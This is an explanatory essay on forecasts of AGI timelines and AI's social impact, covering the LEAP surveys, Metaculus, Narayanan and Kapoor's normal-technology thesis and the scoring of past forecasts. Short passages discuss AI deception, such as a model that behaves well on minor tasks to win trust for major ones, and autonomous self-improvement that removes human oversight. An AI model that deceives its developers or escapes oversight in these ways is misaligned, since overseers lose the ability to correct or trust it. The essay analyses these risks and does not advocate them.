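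LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
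- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same publication gives a different definition, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A respondent who used that definition would be estimating the date of a harder achievement.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 if it happened. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

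The date of 2050 thus leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 on these figures. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers rather than each person's own answers.

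LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project disagree about how soon AI will reach similar milestones, and definitions don't explain the gap. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of reaching LEAP's similar milestone by 2039. Some of the difference arises because the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown and LEAP requires a commercial product that most panellists agree meets its definition, but these conditions seem unlikely to account for more than a decade.

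LEAP first asked about AI's effect on society in the summer of 2025 and repeated the question in its eighth wave. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, electricity is a level 8 "technology of the century", agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. For 2040, experts now give AI a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most participants changed their forecasts little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

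These answers seem inconsistent with the AGI dates. Experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but only about a 20% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. They may think AI can transform society while still failing at some office jobs, which is quite possible, or they may not have compared the two answers.

Most of the expert panellists (57.5%) think AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years will be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But about two thirds of each group expect people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought that AI's potential to spread misinformation, strengthen authoritarian control or worsen inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern.

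The experts behind LEAP's averages also disagreed widely about particular achievements. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the first results, reports that the most bullish quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least bullish quarter expected only 10%. The most bullish quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, which it did in 2026, and the least bullish quarter gave a 30% chance.

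### The "rapid progress" error

For LEAP's best-known forecast, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures. The institute at first wrongly reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

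But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities that the scenarios will happen. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

The expected share depends on both the chance of rapid progress and how people would vote in each case. If p is the chance that progress is truly rapid, a the share of panellists who would then choose "rapid", and b the share who would choose it anyway, the expected share is

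s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For example, a forecaster might think rapid progress only 10% likely, expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it came, and expect 17% to choose "rapid" even if it didn't. That forecaster's correct answer to LEAP's question would be about 23%. Another forecaster, who expected the panel to be unanimously right, would give the same answer only if they thought rapid progress 23% likely. Readers therefore can't work out from the published figure alone how likely forecasters thought rapid progress was.

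The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* in December 2025, and suspected that many panellists had also misread the long question. If they had entered their own probabilities, the original report would have been right by accident, but this can't be checked. The institute had asked panellists to forecast a future vote because it can score and reward such forecasts, whereas whether progress was "rapid" is a matter of opinion. It corrected its report and the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the major findings stood. The corrected statement is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger's summary repeats the uncorrected version.

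The scenarios also make the result hard to interpret. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours, and robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, so "slow" covers everything from these abilities to no progress at all.

### Prediction platforms and official scenarios

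Public forecasting platforms have given earlier dates than LEAP. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter and revise a prediction, the combined forecast around the end of 2024 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In 2020 the median had been about fifty years away. Metaculus's definition is stricter than LEAP's in that the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, while LEAP's test has no physical tasks. It is looser in that the system need only pass a long conversation test and a set of examinations, not outdo top professionals in every office occupation. These differences explain part of the gap of almost twenty years between the two medians. Metaculus's forecasters are also self-selected, and people who find AI exciting are probably more likely to take part.

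Official bodies have mostly avoided naming a year for AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress slows or levels off, continues at about its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically as AI takes over AI research. A range of scenarios is arguably more useful to a government than a median, because a policy that works only if AGI arrives in 2050 is a poor one even if 2050 is the best single guess.

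In the report's pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed within the next few years, with two years bringing as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters put the chance at 18%, which is still low given how much such an AI would add to the research workforce. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before, which makes 8% look too low, although that estimate covers only one company.

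### How far to trust the answers

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. That is a normal rate for so large a survey, but it leaves room for bias if people with short timelines are keener to answer. Paul Christiano worked through a similar worry about the survey's risk figures in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* in January 2024. If a share s of respondents hold some view, and people who hold it are k times as likely to respond, the true share is

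p = s / [s + k × (1 − s)]

If people who held a view were three times as likely to respond as those who didn't, a view held by half the respondents would be held by only a quarter of the people invited. There is little sign of such an imbalance. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received about $50, and just 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts did measure one bias in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, but they were only 84% as likely as average to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

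Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results could be biased by who enters the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who are optimistic about a field's potential may be more likely to join it. Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample is tiny, but the finding suggests that a survey of published authors could give later dates than a survey of company researchers, many of whom now publish little.

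Researchers know which methods are working and which obstacles are serious, but they have no special knowledge of future investment, regulation or chip supply, and few have practice in estimating probabilities. The gap between their forecasts for tasks and for jobs suggests that many had no settled date in mind before AI Impacts asked. Averaging thousands of answers cancels individual mistakes but not shared ones. Still, knowing the subject seems to help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had predicted the previous eighteen months of progress more accurately than superforecasters, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

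The age of the answers is a bigger problem than who gave them. The 2023 survey predates AI agents that can work for hours, and AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the December 2024 round. Even LEAP's forecasts go out of date quickly. When the eighth wave opened in April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there would take less than one and a half doublings, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in early 2027.

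## The forecast of gradual change over decades

The forecasts above mostly concern what AI will be able to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people pay too much attention to this, because even very capable AI would take decades to transform society. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared.

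In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They claim that AI will remain a tool under human control, and that people and institutions will decide how to use it, as they did with earlier technologies. They regard this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but decline to look beyond it, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

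### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave examples of each stage, ways to measure it and things that slow it down:

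| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps people at work | AI that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

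On this account, a sudden breakthrough in methods is quite possible, but it could not suddenly change the economy because the later stages would still have to happen.

Products develop slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero took a few hours to become better at chess than any human, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving allows tests on harder roads, which yield data that improves the driving further. That loop took more than twenty years because crashes can kill, so companies could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that caution helped companies compete. Waymo, which had a reputation for careful testing, pulled ahead of its rivals, while Cruise was set back when it lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A handful of companies is too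 few to establish a general rule.

AI also faces obstacles in safer kinds of work. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so AI has to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy concerns limit how much of this experience AI companies can pool. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

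Benchmarks don't measure most of these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade, but automating it would change the profession little. AI that could draft court filings would change the profession, but its work is hard to grade because reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good filing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work.

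Narayanan (2026) added his team's measurements of AI reliability in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of its tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at any of them. A business could use the first agent for the tasks it handles, but the second would be nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that accuracy can rise without a similar gain in reliability. However, unreliability is partly a technical problem, and if researchers solve it, one of the barriers will disappear without any institution having to change.

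### Work as directing and checking

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence would make human labour unnecessary. They argue that people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power over their surroundings, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. People do not have to hand over control as long as they can use AI to keep up with AI acting alone.

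Chess is an exception, because speed of calculation decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion will be hard to test, because few ethics boards would approve an experiment that did participants serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to experiments in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly.

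Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there's no reason to think they are near the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their argument doesn't depend on biology, because people forecast well thanks to data, training and tools. But this doesn't establish that a person will always improve on what the tools can do alone, and in chess people no longer do.

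If this forecast is right, more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the result. Industrial workers went through a similar change, from making things by hand to operating and monitoring machines. In 2026, Narayanan gave the example of software engineering, which he divided into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. He estimated that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work. If that third took no time and the rest didn't change, each engineer would produce 1.5 times as much, which is a large gain but no reason to lay off the engineers. The calculation fails if AI also learns to decide what to build and to deliver the product.

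Managers wouldn't need to approve everything AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, reversible actions, and automatic shut-offs. They expect companies to adopt these methods mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

### How far the electrification comparison holds

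The main historical evidence for slow change is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains took nearly forty years to show up after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. *AI's three stage revolution* describes the transition. Factories had distributed power through shafts and belts, and at first electric motors turned the same belts. Engineers could arrange a factory to suit the flow of materials only once each machine had its own motor. Owners also had to learn, by trial and error, to hire and train workers differently and give them more freedom.

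The comparison is weakest on buildings and machinery. The owner of a working steam-powered factory had good reason not to scrap it, whereas a firm can start using AI on computers it already has. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people who have access to a tool don't necessarily use it well. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day.

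But the same example also supports the opposite view. OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that picked a suitable model automatically, and use of the thinking models then rose dramatically without users changing their habits.

David's forty years therefore can't be applied directly to AI. If half of that delay came from replacing factory buildings and machinery, AI would still need about twenty years for the other half. Even that may be too long, because AI can write the new procedures, connect the software and train the staff, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. On the other hand, cheap software doesn't make institutions more flexible. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

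### The dangers and the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what people and organisations will do with AI, because they think it does harm mainly when people use it. They take accidents and deliberate misuse seriously but put more weight on slower damage: discrimination, inequality, lost jobs in particular occupations, concentrated power, a weaker free press and mass surveillance. One of Narayanan's World Bank slides reads "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". Their precedent is again the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and political upheaval along with growth.

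To prevent misuse, they would rely mainly on defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so training models to refuse harmful requests will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters and secure browsers work regardless of who wrote the message. For the same reason, they would prevent biological attacks mainly by restricting dangerous materials and equipment.

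They call catastrophic *misalignment*, in which AI acts against the intentions of its makers or users, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They argue that if an AI would steal paperclips because somebody asked for them quickly, it would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

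This argument works for clumsy AI but not for deceptive AI, which would behave well in minor jobs in order to get major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but their forecast then depends on research succeeding, although they set out to show that control needs no technical breakthrough. They also leave out military AI, a large omission from an account of who will hold power.

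Their preferred policy is *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit harm. It includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting and better AI tools for defenders. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few models and vulnerable to the same flaws, much as the wide use of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. It would also concentrate power, which they consider one of the main dangers.

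They acknowledge that the two policies conflict. Downloadable models make society more resilient if AI is normal, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They advise encouraging open models cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They also refuse to weigh the two cases by probability, because they have no similar past events to base an estimate on. But governments still have to choose, and encouraging open models makes sense only if uncontrollable AI seems fairly unlikely in the near future.

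### What the authors said as AI improved

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their economic forecast but now give more prominence to the condition it depends on. In the September 2025 guide, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. Narayanan stated this condition at the start of his July 2026 keynote, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred.

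He still did not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. He argued that existing models could transform the economy even if they never improved, but that this would take a couple of decades, as firms integrated them and governments revised their rules. He rejected the idea of a national race to AGI because the country that reached some milestone first would still have most of this work ahead of it.

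In September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI had automated, Narayanan denied that the figures implied an intelligence explosion. He expected people to keep doing the work that is too vague to specify as a task, and he welcomed this bottleneck because it gives them chances to oversee the process. But he warned that fully autonomous self-improvement could remove those chances, and called it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

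This was a real change from his earlier position. O'Reilly had quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual patterns, and that AI safety required no extraordinary steps such as a pause or a ban on open-source AI. He now sees a danger inside the laboratory, although he still thinks the economic barriers lie outside it.

More capable models alone won't change the authors' minds, since their argument already allows for rapid progress in methods. Evidence against their view would include recursive self-improvement, fast adoption of AI for consequential tasks, or clearly superhuman forecasting or persuasion. They also plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. If they are wrong, they expect their whole view to be wrong, not just parts of it. Adoption is hard to use as a test because the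 data arrive late and the two camps already disagree about whether current adoption is fast.

### Williams's responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams concedes more to the case for imminent superintelligence. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks that case into three claims: AI will soon do most AI research, this will quickly make it far better than people at virtually everything, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Williams accepts the direction of each claim but leans towards doubting its speed and scale. On this view, self-improvement would be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. He calls this scepticism "responsible" because it takes account of how fast AI is improving and doesn't rest on the assumption that people have some ability machines could never copy.

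One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a sound starting point, but it can justify less doubt than it seems to. If somebody gives such a transformation a 2% chance, then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if it is coming than if it isn't, the chance rises to about 17%, which is still unlikely but far too high for a government to ignore. Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

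Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a coherent middle position exists between their view and that of *AI 2027*, though Williams's distinction suggests that one does. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research and eventually surpass people, but over twenty years instead of two.

Williams also cites evidence against one of Narayanan's claims. In July, Narayanan said AI seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The result fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where answers are verifiable, since a computer can check a proof, but it is much harder to describe as a narrow exception.

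### Agents that carry out their own deployment

The most direct objection to the normal-technology thesis is that AI may be able to do the slow work of adoption itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. To capture knowledge that workers have never written down, theahura suggests paying enough people to let an AI company record them at work and training the next model on the recordings.

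This objection gives good reason to expect faster change in office work, but much less reason to expect it in medicine. Capable agents could connect a firm's software, document its procedures and test the results, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take people years. But this work would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for a decade, and it would not oblige a legislature to change the law.

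New companies run by AI might avoid reorganisation, since they would have no old habits to change. Narayanan replies that AI which owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for dignity and democracy, even if it followed its instructions perfectly. This is a reason to forbid such companies, not evidence that nobody will create them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his position strange for a related reason. It interprets him as expecting AI that chief executives could trust with most of their big decisions, and disputes that such AI would be normal.

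Powerful AI can also matter before many people use it. Williams notes that in 2026 AI found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. A single company or intelligence agency could exploit such discoveries before anyone else adopts the technology. In *AI 2027*, the crucial decisions about Agent-4 concern its use inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that internal use is also deployment, which governments can regulate. But they forecast decades of delay because millions of people and firms must change how they work, and an AI laboratory that uses its own model has far fewer people to persuade.

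## How accurate past forecasts have been

For most of AI's history, its best-known forecasts were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Simon also overestimated what machines would be able to do when he wrote in 1965 that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would obviously be better at the work. He misjudged the job more than the technology, since AI has become good at finding particular conditions on scans, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

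More recently, company leaders have made predictions that did not come true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five famous predictions with known outcomes and counts four as misses. Besides Hinton's, the misses are Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their fame are a poor sample, and hit-or-miss grading treats a prediction that comes true six months late like one that never does. Todd allows for lateness and finds company leaders only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

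A forecast's grade also depends on its wording. *AI 2027* describes the programming agents of 2025 as working more like employees than assistants. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated that passage "fairly accurate", yet Altman's similar prediction counts as a miss.

### The 2022 tournament

The one hit on the Ledger's list is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI achieved it in July 2025, and most trained forecasters had not seen it coming. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

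| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four errors in the same direction are stronger evidence against a forecaster than one unlikely event, which proves little. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models improved all four results, so it's fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI.

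Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions, out of 172, with known answers. Experts' enthusiasm for a technology seems to have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts in climate technology expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more.

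Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which a simple rule is hard to beat. Even so, anyone who rejects a trend in AI should have a specific reason to expect it to break.

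### Mathematics

The largest known errors are in forecasts about mathematical research. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. In the December 2024 survey, Todd reports, the median date for solving a comparable problem was about 2054.

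In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years but waited less than two.

More recent forecasts did better, but not by much. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the 10% is spread evenly over the months to the end of 2027, it implies only about a 5% chance by September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

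In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people were making predictions that at least one was likely to be right.

The median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035 in mid-2026. Only 17 people had answered, and the conditions were stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may never count. But journals don't take nine years to publish a proof, so these forecasters too must have expected much slower progress.

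The forecast for mathematics was wrong by almost thirty years, but proofs are unusually easy to check, so this is no reason to expect a similar error in forecasts for medicine or law. The error does discredit the claim that current methods could only rearrange what people already knew, which was one reason people expected slow progress in every field.

### The LEAP panel's forecasts

The outcomes of several other LEAP questions are now known. Most of the comparisons below come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and has scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

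| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard set (programming problems) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030; Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
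| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Every group underestimated AI progress, by more on tests than on use at work. Todd expected more of AI than most panellists did, but his forecasts for both benchmarks were still far too low. He may prove too optimistic only on revenue, where his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

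The programming result is a little less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, a level the median expert had expected in 2030. A commenter on the post points out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one. On a test this short, solving a few problems by luck can make a forecast look years off.

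Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equally hard to gain. If ability improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Correcting the second mistake would not have been enough to forecast FrontierMath scores accurately. A common method is to convert a score p into odds, p/(1 − p), and assume that the odds grow by a constant factor each year. The best score was 24% at the end of 2024 and about 41% a year later, so the odds rose from 0.32 to 0.69, a factor of about 2.2. Another year at that rate would have brought the score to 60%, but it had reached 94% by the following September.

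People who expected rapid progress made better short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They overestimated the score on one programming benchmark, expecting 88% when the best model got 81%, and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when the result was 82%.

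Some forecasters had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had already beaten the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement, a year early.

Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the $6.4 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the end of 2024, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error.

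### Scoring the scenarios

The AI Futures Project scores *AI 2027* by how fast events are unfolding relative to the scenario, so a score of 50% would mean they are unfolding half as fast as it predicted. The group's estimate rose from about 65% in February 2026 to 70–90% in August, which Todd considers one of the best records of any forecast. The later figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, because the group stopped counting some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 that AI had failed to reach.

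Results for individual measures also differed widely from the average. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. But at the end of 2025, AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, which Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start. The time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the trajectory their model implied, but 66% when measured against the one they published, which contained an error.

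The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI laboratories into a national project in mid-2026, but this has not happened. The group's largest error was expecting far more public attention to AI than polls have shown.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. If events from April 2025 onward move at 90% of the scenario's pace, this transition would fall between March 2027 and spring 2028. At 70%, it would fall between October 2027 and early 2029. This calculation assumes that the second half of the scenario is as sound as the first. So far, events have mostly tested the scenario's straight-line trends, but its most important claim is that progress will exceed those trends.

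Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes much to an earlier piece, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It is a year-by-year story in which companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that handle images as well as text, and chatbots become popular with the public. Some developments came sooner than he predicted. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories more than they have.

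Williams judges that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has held up surprisingly well and contrasts it with the superforecasters' 2.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people remember this scenario for its success, and nobody has scored the many others from that time. But Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, has also come fairly close, with thousands of people watching, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

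### Where caution was right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or total employment by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. This favours cautious forecasters only slightly, because *AI 2027* also places its large economic changes after 2026.

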